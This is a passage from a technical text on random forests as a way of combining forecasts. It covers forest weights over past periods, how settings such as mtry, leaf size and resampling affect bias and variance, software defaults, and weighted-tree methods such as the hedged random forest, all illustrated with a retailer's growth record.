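### A forest as a weighted average of past outcomes

A tree predicts the mean outcome in a leaf, so it gives equal weight to every past period in that leaf and no weight to the rest. Averaging the trees averages these weights. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, writes the weight of past period i, for a new set of component forecasts x, as

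wᵢ(x) = (1/B) × Σₜ 1{i shares x's leaf in tree t} / (number of periods in that leaf),

where the sum runs over the B trees and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The forest's prediction is then Σ wᵢ(x)yᵢ. If the trees use bootstrap samples, a period counts once for each time it appears in the sample.

Suppose the retailer grows three trees on the full original record, with one randomly drawn forecast available at each split and at least two quarters in each leaf. To reach the leaf for A = 2.5 and B = 4.5, the first tree splits on A twice, the second splits on B twice, and the third splits on B and then on A.

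| Quarter | Outcome | Weight in tree 1 | Weight in tree 2 | Weight in tree 3 | Weight in forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Prediction | | 2.50 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 3.72 |

Quarter 3 shares a leaf with the new forecasts in all three trees, so it gets the most weight. The other four quarters get none. The weighted average of the outcomes is 3.72, the same as the average of the three trees' predictions.

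Meinshausen uses the same weights to estimate the whole distribution of the outcome. In this example, quarters with growth of 3 percent or less have a total weight of 0.61, so the estimated probability of growth that low is 61 percent. Three trees and eight quarters are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but the calculation is the same for a large forest.

Meinshausen credits this view of forests to Lin and Jeon (2006), whose *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors* treats a forest as a way of weighting "potential nearest neighbors". A leaf is a box, so if it contains the new forecasts and those of some past quarter, it also contains every quarter that lies between them on both A and B. If trees use the full record and give each quarter its own leaf, a quarter can get weight only if no other quarter lies between it and the new point. For A = 2.5 and B = 4.5, only quarters 2, 3,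 6 and 7 qualify; quarter 5 does not, because quarter 2 lies in between. The splits determine how much weight each potential neighbour gets, so closeness depends on which forecasts have separated high outcomes from low ones in the past.

A forecaster can use the weights to see which past periods a forecast relies on. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (2024) does this for forecasts of inflation, GDP growth and recessions after the pandemic. It treats the weights like a portfolio of past periods, measuring how concentrated it is and how much it changes over time. Klieber (2026) adds that macroeconomic data sets often have far more predictors than periods, so a list of periods may be easier to examine than a list of predictors.

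### Measuring the smoothness

Curth and colleagues use the same weights to measure how much a forest smooths. One divided by the sum of the squared weights gives an effective number of neighbours, which equals k when k periods have equal weight. The forest in the retailer's example has 3.2 effective neighbours, compared with 2, 2 and 3 for the separate trees. If the weights did not depend on the outcomes, the variance of the prediction would be the noise variance divided by this number. Because they do, the true variance is higher, but in simulations the measure still ranked forests well by variance.

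When each tree is grown on the full record and has a separate leaf for every period, the forest smooths only at new inputs, as the previous section explained. This difference between old and new inputs also appeared in smaller trees and in trees grown on bootstrap samples, but it shrank quickly as the trees became shallower.

In another experiment, Curth and colleagues moved the test inputs gradually away from the recorded ones. The effective number of neighbours rose with the distance, even though the forests did not change. So when a forecaster enters an unusual set of component forecasts, the forest will tend to average over more past periods. Considering fewer inputs at each split also increased the smoothing, which lowered the error up to a point and then raised it.

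Curth and colleagues propose three mechanisms by which this smoothing makes forests more accurate than single trees:

- Averaging over more outcomes reduces the effect of noise in each of them.
- Many different trees fit the record equally well but differ in how well they predict new cases, and averaging protects against drawing a bad one.
- An average of trees can take shapes that no single tree can. No stump, for example, can rise in five steps like the average at the start of this section.

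They call a poor fit that even the best available tree or forest would have "representation bias".

To separate the last two mechanisms from the first, they removed all noise from the outcomes. Forests still predicted better than single trees at new inputs. They then grew 50 versions of each model on the same data, differing only in their random draws, and used the test outcomes to identify the best version. With random splitting, the best forest had a much lower error than the best single tree, which is evidence of lower representation bias. The forests also differed less from their best version than the trees did.

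The disagreement with the textbook view, that forests beat their own trees only by reducing variance, is mostly about definitions. The standard decomposition counts the last two mechanisms as variance, in the part that comes from growing trees randomly on a given record. The noise-free experiment does show that forests can help even without noise to average away. But component forecasts usually leave a lot of noise in the outcome, so the first mechanism probably matters most when combining them.

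### Keeping only the largest weights

If most of the weight falls on a few past periods, those alone might be enough for a forecast. Koster and Krüger (2024) tested this on 18 data sets in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*. They grew forests of 1,000 trees on 70 percent of each data set. For each test case, they kept only the k largest weights, rescaled them to add up to one, and compared the resulting forecast with the full forest's. The table gives the median change in error across the data sets, and its last column uses a score for the whole forecast distribution.

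| Weights kept | Squared error of the point forecast | Error of the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +22% | +25% |
| 5 | +12% | +14% |
| 10 | +2% | +5% |
| 20 | −2% | 0% |
| 50 | −5% | −2% |

Ten weights were nearly as good as all of them for point forecasts, and 50 were slightly better. The weights were very uneven. The training sets had at least 4,500 observations, but the 50 largest weights made up more than half of the total in most data sets.

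Dropping weights can help because a forest estimates them with error. Koster and Krüger illustrate this with a model of 100 possible outcomes, in which five important ones have a total probability of 0.8. If the forest estimates the five large weights precisely but the other 95 very noisily, their formula gives an expected squared error of 0.892 with all the weights and 0.880 with only the top five, even though all the estimates are correct on average. If the small weights are precise too, using all 100 weights lowers the error to 0.872.

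A forecaster with eighty quarters should not expect the same gains, because keeping 50 weights would leave out less than half of the record. Dropping weights also tended to work poorly where the inputs had little predictive value. On a data set of transport delays in Zurich, keeping three weights raised the squared error by 33 percent, and even keeping 50 did slightly worse than the full forest. When the inputs contain no information, the best forecast weights all past outcomes equally. Component forecasts for distant horizons may come close to this case. The shorter list still helps explain a forecast, since a forecaster can present five past quarters and their weights as scenarios.

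### The range of past outcomes

The weights in a forest are never negative and add up to one. It follows that

ŷ(x) = Σ wᵢ(x)yᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢ(x) × max(y) = max(y),

and by the same argument the prediction is never below the lowest past outcome. The retailer's outcomes run from 1 to 7 percent, so no forest grown on this record can predict growth of 8 percent, whatever the component forecasts are. If every leaf must contain at least two different quarters, the limit is even lower, at 6.5, the mean of the two highest outcomes. More trees or different random subsets cannot raise it. Once the component forecasts are above every threshold in every tree, the weights stop changing and the response is flat.

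If A and B were both 10, their simple average would be 10, and a regression of past outcomes on the simple average would predict 11.3. Like a forest's prediction, this is a weighted sum of past outcomes with weights that add up to one, but some of the weights are negative. Quarter 4, when growth was lowest, gets a weight of −0.54, while quarters 5 and 8 get 0.73 each. Negative weights allow a regression to predict values outside the range of past outcomes, which a forest cannot do.

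This limit may matter little for growth rates, which can stay within their past range for decades, but sales in dollars can pass their previous maximum every year, so trending data need the remedies covered in a later section. The limit helps when component forecasts are absurd, like some of the GDP nowcasts in Kozyrev's study, because a forest's prediction would have stayed within the range of past growth. But it would also keep the prediction within that range if the extreme forecasts were right, for example before the deepest recession on record.

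## How the settings of a forest trade bias against variance

A forecaster can change a forest's bias, variance and smoothness through its settings, but no setting can take its predictions outside the range of past outcomes. The table gives the usual effect of changing one setting while the others stay fixed. The bias and variance in the table are those of a single tree. A forest has the same bias as its trees, and a large forest's variance is a single tree's variance multiplied by the correlation between trees.

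| Change | Bias of a tree | Variance of a tree | Tree correlation | Response of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trees | same | same | same | finer steps |
| Smaller mtry | usually higher | same or higher | lower | smoother |
| Larger leaves | higher | lower | usually higher | smoother, but flatter at the extremes |
| Smaller resamples | higher | higher | lower | smoother |
| No replacement, same sample size | slightly lower | slightly lower | higher | less smooth |
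| Random thresholds | usually higher | usually higher | lower | smoother |

### Number of trees

Once the record is fixed, the trees are independent draws, so adding more of them only removes simulation noise, the part of the prediction that depends on the computer's random numbers. In the earlier example with σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.6, this noise has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ²/B, or 1.6/B. If two analysts used the same record and settings but different random numbers, their forecasts would typically differ by 0.18 points with 100 trees, 0.08 with 500 and 0.04 with 2,000. Random splitting raised (1 − ρ)σ² from 1.6 to about 2.9 in that example, so the forest needs about 80 percent more trees than bagging to reduce the noise to the same level.

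Probst, Wright and Boulesteix (2018) report in *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* that the first 100 trees often bring the biggest gain and that, for squared error, more trees are always better. An automated search for the best number therefore tends to pick the largest it is allowed to try, as Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026) point out in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* Their alternative compares the out-of-bag scores of forests that differ in size by a factor of 1.5 to find the smallest forest at which the score has levelled off to within a chosen tolerance, such as 0.1 percent. On most standard benchmarks this gave fewer trees than the common rule of thumb, but on some data sets with thousands of inputs it gave more.

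Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2019) counted extra trees as extra complexity. On that view, forests show "double descent", in which error rises as a model starts to overfit and then falls again as the model grows further. Zhou and Mentch (2021), in *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs*, repeated the experiment on images of handwritten digits. The error also dropped sharply when they averaged 500 trees with only ten leaves each. These trees did not come close to fitting the training data perfectly, so the drop comes from averaging.

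### mtry when many forecasters are weak

Lowering mtry makes the trees less alike, but the cost in bias depends on how many component forecasts are uninformative. If q of the p component forecasts are informative, the chance that a split has at least one of them among its m candidates is

1 − C(p − q, m)/C(p, m),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The next table uses 20 component forecasts, of which 3 are informative. Its last column covers four splits in a row, which is how many it takes to cut 80 quarters down to five by repeated halving.

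| mtry | Chance that a split is offered an informative forecast | Expected number of such splits out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 28% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 68% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 89% | 3.6 |
| 20 | 100% | 4.0 |

At mtry 1, 85 percent of the splits use an irrelevant forecast. Such a split reduces the number of past outcomes the prediction is based on without making those outcomes more relevant.

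Even when an informative forecast is among the candidates, an irrelevant one can give the best split by chance. This happens easily deep in a tree, where a group may contain only ten quarters. If noise hid the signal completely, all 20 forecasts would be equally likely to give the best split, and the informative ones would get 15 percent of the splits at any mtry. The true share lies between 15 percent and the figure in the table, so a larger mtry helps most near the top of the tree, where the groups are large.

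A forecaster who suspects that many of the input forecasts are useless can raise mtry or drop the worst ones first. Removing ten of the 17 useless forecasts and lowering mtry from 6 to 3 would leave the chance that a split has at least one informative candidate almost unchanged, at 71 percent. But the tree would then compare an informative candidate with about two useless ones on average instead of about five, so it would less often choose a useless one by chance. However, identifying the useless forecasts from a short record is difficult.

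As noted earlier, most weak forecasters are not useless in this sense. Probst and colleagues cite work that recommends a small mtry when many inputs are relevant, so that the weaker ones can contribute. They also cite experiments on regression problems with few inputs, in which an mtry equal to the square root of p did better than p/3. For 20 component forecasts, that means an mtry of 4 instead of 6.

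### Size and type of resample

Drawing fewer periods for each tree has a similar effect to lowering mtry. Two trees share 51 quarters on average if each uses 64 of 80, but 20 if each uses 40, so their errors are less correlated with the smaller samples. Each tree is also less accurate because it has less data. Probst and colleagues cite a study by Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez in which samples smaller than the standard size gave better results on most data sets, although the best size varied. Very small samples flatten the response, as the previous section explained.

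Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez also found no substantial difference between drawing with and without replacement once the sample size was right, which agrees with the earlier results on half-samples. A bootstrap sample of 80 quarters contains only about 51 different ones, so a forecaster who stops using replacement should also draw fewer quarters. Replacement also affects the leaves, because each quarter in a bootstrap sample appears 1.6 times on average, so a leaf with five rows contains only about three different quarters.

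If every tree uses all 80 quarters once, random splitting is the only source of differences between trees, and out-of-bag error can't be computed. Accuracy doesn't necessarily suffer. On a test problem in *Understanding Random Forests*, forests did better without the bootstrap. Duroux and Scornet (2016), in *Impact of subsampling and pruning on random forests*, found that forests with a well-chosen limit on the number of leaves were about as accurate as standard bootstrapped forests with larger trees. Limiting the leaves and resampling the data may therefore partly substitute for each other. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, called the role of the bootstrap "still poorly understood".

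### Random thresholds

An ordinary tree tries every threshold on each candidate input. Extremely randomised trees, which Geurts, Ernst and Wehenkel introduced in 2006, draw one random threshold for each candidate and keep the best of these splits.

On the retailer's original record, an ordinary stump splits A at 3.5, where its prediction jumps from 2 to 6. Suppose many stumps instead split A at random thresholds between 1.0 and 6.4, its lowest and highest values. When A rises from 3.4 to 3.6, 3.7 percent of these stumps change their prediction, and their average prediction rises by 0.15 points, compared with 4 points for the ordinary stump.

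The response also becomes flatter. Many of the random thresholds are poorly placed, so the average prediction rises only from 2.3 to 5.7 over the whole range of A. Deeper trees would recover some of the lost range. Random thresholds do more harm when many inputs are irrelevant, because a tree may split on a useless forecast when the threshold for an informative one is badly placed.

Random thresholds also make the trees less sensitive to noise in individual outcomes. Restating growth in quarter 3 can't move a random threshold, although it can change which candidate split is chosen. With an mtry of 1 there is only one candidate, so the restatement changes only the means of the leaves that contain quarter 3. Probst and colleagues report that trees with random thresholds are the fastest to grow, and that no splitting rule has proved generally more accurate than the others.

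### Leaf size

For a single tree, the best leaf size depends on the noise. Surjanovic, Henrey and Loughin (2024), in *Alpha-Trimming*, consider a straight-line response with slope β, noise with standard deviation σ, and n periods spread evenly over leaves of equal width. In a long record, the number of leaves that minimises the squared error is approximately

(β²n / 6σ²)^(1/3).

The example in the first section had a slope of 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 and 80 periods, which gives seven leaves. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.4 reduces the number of leaves to four.

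A forest can use trees with more leaves, because averaging removes some of their variance. If averaging removed 70 percent of the variance and left the bias unchanged, the best number of leaves in this example would rise from seven to ten. The risk with large leaves is that they narrow the range of possible forecasts. If the retailer grew trees on the full record with at least four quarters in each leaf, no forecast could be below 2 or above 6.

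Researchers disagree about whether a forest needs a limit on tree size. Zhou and Mentch note that Breiman pruned trees in his 1996 paper on bagging but advised against pruning in his 2001 paper on random forests.

### The case against pruning

Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *To Bag is to Prune*, argues that a random forest in effect prunes its own trees. A greedy tree never revisits a split, so growing it further doesn't change the splits near the top. Eventually the outcomes within a group differ only by noise. The best prediction for a new case in that group is then the group's mean, which is what a perfectly pruned tree would predict. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until the new case shares a leaf with a single past outcome. If this outcome is effectively a random draw from the group, it varies from tree to tree, and the average across trees approaches the group's mean despite the useless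 splits.

This doesn't work for an ordinary regression with too many inputs. Adding a useless input changes all the coefficients, including those on the useful inputs, and averaging only partly corrects the resulting errors.

Goulet Coulombe tested the argument on data from five models: a tree, a linear model and Friedman's three functions. The training samples had 400 observations, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 or 1. As single trees grew deeper, they typically became more accurate and then less accurate, whereas forests never lost accuracy as their trees grew deeper. The forests' accuracy changed with depth almost as it did for an ideal ensemble, in which each tree had its own independent sample.

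A forest with default settings beat a single pruned tree on 18 of 20 other data sets. Six of these data sets covered US GDP growth, unemployment and inflation, with 212 quarters and about 600 inputs. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, the forest explained 35 percent of the variance in the test period, and the pruned tree explained 18 percent. But this comparison doesn't settle the question, because it includes no forest of pruned trees.

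Goulet Coulombe also suggests that human forecasters may build their rules greedily and overfit them. Averaging their forecasts would then prune these rules in the same way, which might partly explain why the simple average does so well. This is a conjecture, since nobody can observe the rules directly.

### The case for shallower trees

Zhou and Mentch regard tree depth as a form of regularisation, like resampling and random splitting. They simulated linear models and varied the maximum number of leaves per tree from two up to the number of observations. With 100 observations and ten inputs, shallow trees worked best at signal-to-noise ratios of 0.05 and 0.14, and the error rose as the trees got deeper. At ratios of 0.42 and 2.07, deeper trees lowered the error until it levelled off. With 500 observations and 100 inputs, deeper trees began to work better at a lower ratio. Bagging showed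 the same patterns.

Surjanovic and colleagues found something similar. In their simulation, the expected outcome was a multiple of the sum of five inputs, the noise had a variance of 1, and the training set had 500 observations. The table gives the root mean squared error on new data for different limits on which groups the trees may split.

| Smallest group that a tree may split | No signal | Ratio of 0.1 | Ratio of 3.75 |
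|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.016 | 1.053 | 1.228 |
| 20 | 1.006 | 1.039 | 1.265 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 1.025 | 1.530 |
| 200 | 0.986 | 1.023 | 1.735 |
| 500 | 0.974 | 1.058 | 2.218 |

The column without signal is a direct test of the self-pruning argument. A forest that pruned itself perfectly would predict the mean of all 500 outcomes and would do as well with a limit of 5 as with a limit of 500. Instead, the squared error was about 0.08 higher with a limit of 5, which is roughly the variance of an average of only a dozen outcomes. The forest with deep trees averaged away much of the noise, but it did not come close to using all 500 outcomes equally because, as the previous section showed, deep trees give most of the weight to past periods that are close to the new case.

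Larger leaves reduced the variance of single trees here but raised the correlation between trees, whereas Probst and colleagues expect the correlation to fall. Trees without splits predict the means of their bootstrap samples, which have a correlation of slightly more than one half. In the forest with a limit of 5, each leaf averages at most about five rows, so a single tree has a variance of at least about 0.2. Since the forest's variance is only about 0.08, the correlation between its trees is at most about 0.4.

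The two sides mostly tested different conditions. Goulet Coulombe's main simulations used ratios of 1 and 4, while the gains from shallow trees appeared at ratios below about 0.4. Goulet Coulombe's forest-fire data set fits the case for shallow trees. The pruned tree explained none of the variance there, but the forest with default settings did worse than predicting the mean. Zhou and Mentch accept that resampling and random splitting may provide enough regularisation at medium and high ratios, which would explain why users often see no benefit from pruning.

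In the table, raising the limit from 5 to 200 lowered the error by only 3 percent when the signal was weak but raised it by 41 percent when the signal was strong. A forecaster who doesn't know how strong the signal is should therefore prefer deep trees. Larger leaves make sense for share returns or growth two years ahead, where even good forecasts explain little of the variation.

A single limit can also be wrong for part of the data, because forecasts may be informative in recessions and nearly useless in calm periods. Surjanovic and colleagues propose alpha-trimming, which grows full trees and then removes branches that reduce the error too little to justify their complexity. The out-of-bag error determines how strict this rule is. On 46 data sets, trimmed forests often beat default forests and were never significantly worse. But the trimmed forests also had a tuned mtry, so pruning may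 not explain the whole gain. Trimmed forests did about as well as forests with a single tuned limit.

### Software defaults

Software packages differ most in mtry. The table gives the defaults for regression in two R packages, randomForest and ranger, and in scikit-learn.

| | randomForest | ranger | scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| mtry | a third of the inputs | square root of the number of inputs | all inputs |
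| mtry with 20 component forecasts | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Splitting stops at | groups of about 5 | groups of about 5 | single observations |
| Sample for each tree | bootstrap | bootstrap | bootstrap |

With its default settings, scikit-learn's random forest for regression is therefore bagging with fully grown trees. A forecaster who wants random splitting has to set `max_features` to a smaller value. Published descriptions of default settings are not always reliable. Surjanovic and colleagues give ranger's default for regression as a third of the inputs, but the package uses the square root. *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) lists a third of the inputs and leaves of five as the defaults for regression, but notes that these are Breiman's recommendations and differ from scikit-learn's settings.

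The minimum of five in the R packages applies to the group before a split, so the resulting leaves can be smaller. In scikit-learn, the option `min_samples_leaf` sets a minimum size for the leaves. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) raises this option from 1 to 3 for one of its forests, to avoid splitting off single observations while data are still scarce. A forecaster with a short record could do the same.

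### What tuning gains

Tuning a forest may improve it very little. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) tested 15 random combinations of settings for forests that classify astronomical objects. On a score that runs from 0 to 1, the average change ranged from a gain of 0.0003 to a loss of 0.0058, depending on the inputs. Tuning was more helpful for XGBoost, a boosting program that grows each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, with average gains of about 0.003 in some scenarios. The forest may have scored lower after tuning because the search used 300,000 objects and the final forest used 2.56 million, so the best settings may have differed.

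Porvatov and colleagues report that tuning the number of trees together with the other settings significantly improved the score. However, they compare the best out-of-bag score from each search, and they acknowledge that picking the best of many noisy scores makes the result look too good. A 2021 review, *Hyperparameter Optimization*, concludes that forests with default settings work reasonably well in many applications but that tuning sometimes helps substantially.

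In a benchmark by Probst and colleagues on 39 classification data sets, the best tuning method lowered the average error rate from 10.5 to 9.2 percent, but two data sets account for more than half of that gain. On each of them, tuning lowered the error rate by about 15 percentage points. One, madelon, has 20 informative inputs and 480 uninformative ones, so with the default mtry of 22, about 40 percent of the splits have only uninformative candidates. The other has an outcome that depends on combinations of six inputs, and the default mtry of 2 was too low to find them reliably.

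Probst and colleagues also cite results from 38 data sets on how much each setting affects the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Tuning mtry raised the area by an average of 0.006, tuning the sample size by 0.004 and tuning the leaf size by 0.001. Sampling without replacement added 0.002. In their own benchmark, tuning mtry, sample size and leaf size together did better than tuning mtry alone.

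A forecaster with eighty quarters has far less data for choosing settings than most of these studies had. Suppose two forests are equally accurate, and their errors are normally distributed, independent over time and correlated with each other at 0.98. Over eighty quarters, the difference between their measured mean squared errors has a standard error of about 4 percent of the mean squared error. A search over a hundred combinations of settings would probably find one that looks several percent better by luck. It is safer to compare a few values of mtry, such as 4, 6 and 20 for 20 component forecasts, and to keep the other settings near their defaults with at least 500 trees. This comparison should also take account of the order of the quarters, which the out-of-bag error ignores.

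## Equal or estimated weights on the trees

A random forest averages its trees' forecasts with equal weights, whatever its settings. This average is itself a forecast combination, with 500 tree forecasts in place of the component forecasts. A forecaster could instead estimate a weight for each tree from its past errors, although the forecast combination puzzle suggests that estimated weights may do worse than equal weights.

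Equal weights are easier to justify for trees than for forecasters. The same random procedure generates every tree, so before the trees are grown, they all have the same expected accuracy and every pair has the same expected covariance, which makes equal weights the best choice. The grown trees differ because some happened to split on useless forecasts near the top. Estimated weights can exploit these differences if the record is long enough to measure them.

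### The hedged random forest

Elliot Beck, Damian Kozbur and Michael Wolf propose such weights in *Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest*. They hold the trees fixed and consider their errors on new cases. Let μ be the vector of the trees' mean errors and Σ the covariance matrix of the errors. If the weights w add up to one, the weighted forest has a mean squared error of

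(w′μ)² + w′Σw.

The first term is the squared mean error of the combination, and the second is the variance of its error. Unlike the tree correlation ρ, these covariances describe variation over cases, not over training samples, and they include the outcome noise that all trees share.

The hedged random forest uses the weights that minimise this expression, with estimates in place of μ and Σ, subject to

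Σwⱼ = 1 and Σ|wⱼ| ≤ κ.

Setting κ to 1 rules out negative weights, because any negative weight would make the absolute values add up to more than one. A larger κ allows negative weights with a total size of up to (κ − 1)/2. With κ = 2, the default, they can add up to −0.5 while the positive weights add up to 1.5. Choosing a portfolio of shares is a similar problem, in which a negative weight means selling short and a cap on κ prevents extreme positions.

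### When a tree deserves a negative weight

Suppose two trees have mean errors of zero, error variances of 4 and 9, and an error covariance of 5. Bates and Granger's formula gives the first tree a weight of (9 − 5)/(4 + 9 − 10) = 4/3, which leaves −1/3 for the second. If the trees predict growth of 3 and 4 percent, the combined forecast is 4/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 4 = 2.67 percent, which is below both trees' predictions.

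The second tree's negative weight makes sense because that tree tends to repeat the first tree's errors and exaggerate them. When the first tree is one point too high, the second is 1.25 points too high on average. If the second tree predicts more than the first, the first is therefore probably too high, and the best correction is to subtract a third of the difference from the first tree's forecast. With two unbiased trees, the less accurate one gets a negative weight whenever the covariance of their errors exceeds the smaller error variance.

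But the forecaster has to estimate the covariance. The next table shows the variance of the combined error when the true covariance equals the estimate of 5 and when it is 3.

| Weights on the two trees | Covariance is 5 | Covariance is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 5.75 | 4.75 |
| 1.00 and 0 (best with κ = 1) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.25 and −0.25 (best with κ = 1.5) | 3.69 | 4.94 |
| 1.33 and −0.33 (best without a cap) | 3.67 | 5.44 |

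If the estimate is wrong, the uncapped weights do worse than equal weights. A cap of 1.5 worsens the result by 0.02 when the estimate is right but improves it by 0.51 when the estimate is wrong.

Negative weights also allow a forest to forecast outside the range of past outcomes. The retailer's outcomes run from 1 to 7 percent, so with κ = 2 the highest possible forecast is 1.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 1 = 10 percent. The forecast reaches 10 percent only if every tree with a positive weight predicts 7 and every tree with a negative weight predicts 1.

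### Five hundred trees and eighty quarters

The covariance matrix of 500 trees has 125,250 distinct entries, but eighty quarters of data provide only eighty errors per tree. Requiring the weights to add up to one and the combined forecast to match all eighty past outcomes gives 81 equations with 500 unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. Without a cap or some other restraint on the weights, the minimisation would return one of these solutions, with zero error on the past outcomes.

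Shrinkage reduces this problem by replacing the estimated matrix Σ̂ with a blend,

αF + (1 − α)Σ̂,

where α lies between 0 and 1. The matrix F gives every tree the average variance and every pair of trees the average covariance. If α is 1 and the mean errors are equal, the trees look identical and the best weights are equal. Shrinkage therefore pulls the weights towards those of an ordinary forest. In the two-tree example, F has variances of 6.5 and a covariance of 5, and an α of 0.5 changes the weights from 1.33 and −0.33 to 0.92 and 0.08.

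This is linear shrinkage. For independent observations, Beck, Kozbur and Wolf use a nonlinear version. When the covariance matrix is estimated from few observations, some combinations of trees look much less variable than they are and others look more variable. Nonlinear shrinkage corrects these variances by different amounts.

### Results on benchmark data

Beck, Kozbur and Wolf tested the hedged forest on 14 data sets with between about 8,000 and 41,000 observations. They drew 200 to 5,000 observations for training, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. Overall, the hedged forest clearly beat the ordinary one, with the largest gains on small training sets. It did worse on one data set, where its root mean squared error was at most 6 percent higher. On two data sets it lowered the error by more than 25 percent with 400 or more training observations, and on one of these by more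 than 40 percent at every training size.

These results are somewhat less impressive than they look. The list of 14 data sets appears to include two of them twice, under different numbers. The forests also used ranger's default mtry, which is often low for regression, so part of the gain may have come from giving less weight to trees that a larger mtry would have improved. In later slides, *(Forecasting Inflation With) The Hedged Random Forest*, Beck, Kozbur and Wolf set mtry to a third of the inputs and used 17 other benchmark data sets, and the hedged forest again did better overall.

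With nonlinear shrinkage, the choice of κ mattered little. Values of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 gave similar results, all better than κ = 1, so allowing negative weights helped. Removing the cap gave the worst results of the five settings, though still better than equal weights on balance. Without shrinkage, removing the cap could make the forecasts very poor when there were about as many training observations as trees. The weights can then only just fit the training data exactly, and usually only by taking extreme values.

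### Other ways to weight trees

Winham and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme in 2013 that weights each tree by its own out-of-bag error. If e is the tree's mean absolute error, one version makes the weight proportional to exp(1/e) and another to (1/e)^λ. They designed the scheme for classification, where the error is a proportion. The first version is awkward for regression because the relative weights depend on the units of the error. If two trees have errors of 1.0 and 1.1 percentage points, the better tree gets 1.1 times the weight of the other. With the same errors recorded as 0.010 and 0.011, the better tree gets almost 9,000 times the weight. Both versions also ignore covariances, so two accurate but nearly identical trees both get large weights. The hedged forest clearly beat this scheme on the 14 data sets.

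Chen, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Weighted Random Forests*, keep the weights non-negative and choose them to minimise

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ(w))² + 2 Σ êᵢ² Pᵢᵢ(w).

The first sum is the weighted forest's squared error on the training data. In the second, êᵢ is an estimate of the noise in period i, and Pᵢᵢ(w) is the weight that the fitted value for period i gives to that period's own outcome. For a single tree, these weights add up to the number of leaves. If the noise variance is σ² in every period, the penalty is therefore 2σ² times the weighted average number of leaves per tree.

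The retailer's stump has two leaves and a squared error of 4 on the original record, and the four-leaf tree has an error of 2. With a weight of w on the stump and the rest on the larger tree, the criterion is

2 + 2w² + 4σ²(2 − w).

If the noise variance σ² is at most 1, the minimum is at w = σ², so a noise variance of 0.5 gives each tree half the weight. Without the penalty, the four-leaf tree would get all the weight because it fits the past data more closely.

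The penalty counts one degree of freedom per leaf, which ignores the extra flexibility from searching for the splits. Chen, Yu and Zhang still prove that in large samples the weighted forest's error approaches that of the best possible non-negative weights for the same trees. The proof requires splits chosen from the data to settle close to their large-sample positions. It doesn't cover fully grown trees, because the size of the smallest leaf must grow at least as fast as √n, and √n is about nine quarters in a record of eighty.

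They tested the method on 12 data sets, with 100 trees per forest and a minimum leaf size of √n, and it had a lower mean squared error than equal weights on all 12. The reduction ranged from 1 percent for the toxicity of chemicals in water to 89 percent for the resistance of yacht hulls, and it was generally larger where the trees' residuals were less correlated.

But equal weights on such shallow trees are a weak benchmark. In their slides, Beck and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 12 data sets, but used deep trees for every method except Chen, Yu and Zhang's. The table gives the mean squared errors for five of the data sets.

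| Data set | Equal weights, deep trees | Hedged forest, deep trees | Chen, Yu and Zhang, shallow trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 11.66 | 10.26 | 12.01 |
| Concrete strength | 32.47 | 25.39 | 39.35 |
| Airfoil noise | 13.27 | 5.43 | 12.30 |
| Aquatic toxicity | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| Yacht resistance | 17.73 | 1.14 | 2.54 |

The hedged forest had the lowest error on 11 of the 12 data sets. The ordinary forest with deep trees beat Chen, Yu and Zhang's method on six, so growing deeper trees can lower error more than optimising the weights on shallow ones. The table can't show which weighting method is better for the same trees, because both depth and weights differ.

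The yacht data suggest that weighting the trees helps most when one input dominates and mtry is small. A hull's resistance depends almost entirely on one of the six inputs, its speed relative to its length. With an mtry of 2, that input is unavailable at two thirds of the splits, so some trees use it far better than others and the weights can favour those trees. Raising mtry would probably achieve much of the same improvement.

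All these schemes give a tree the same weight whatever the inputs are. *Adaptive Forests For Classification* (2025) proposes weights that change with the inputs. A forecaster using such weights would rely on different trees in slumps and booms.

### Do training errors flatter deep trees?

The hedged forest does not penalize leaves. Beck, Kozbur and Wolf estimate μ and Σ from each tree's errors on the whole training set, including the tree's own bootstrap sample. Deep trees fit that sample almost exactly, so the measured errors are too small.

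They answer that only the relative sizes of the errors matter. If every error is too small by the same factor c, the estimated mean squared error is too small by a factor of c² for every set of weights, so the same weights still minimise it.

This answer is only partly convincing. It fails if some trees are much deeper than others, as with the retailer's stump and four-leaf tree. Trees in one forest follow the same stopping rule, so training errors understate their true errors to a similar degree. But training errors distort covariances more than variances. Suppose every tree gives each period its own leaf. A tree then has errors only on the 37 percent of periods that its sample left out, and two trees both have errors on only 14 percent. The estimated variances shrink to 37 percent of their true values and the covariances to 14 percent, which makes the trees look less correlated than they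 are. In the two-tree example, the weights would change from 1.33 and −0.33 to 0.77 and 0.23. The method would hedge too little, which is a fairly safe mistake because it resembles extra shrinkage.

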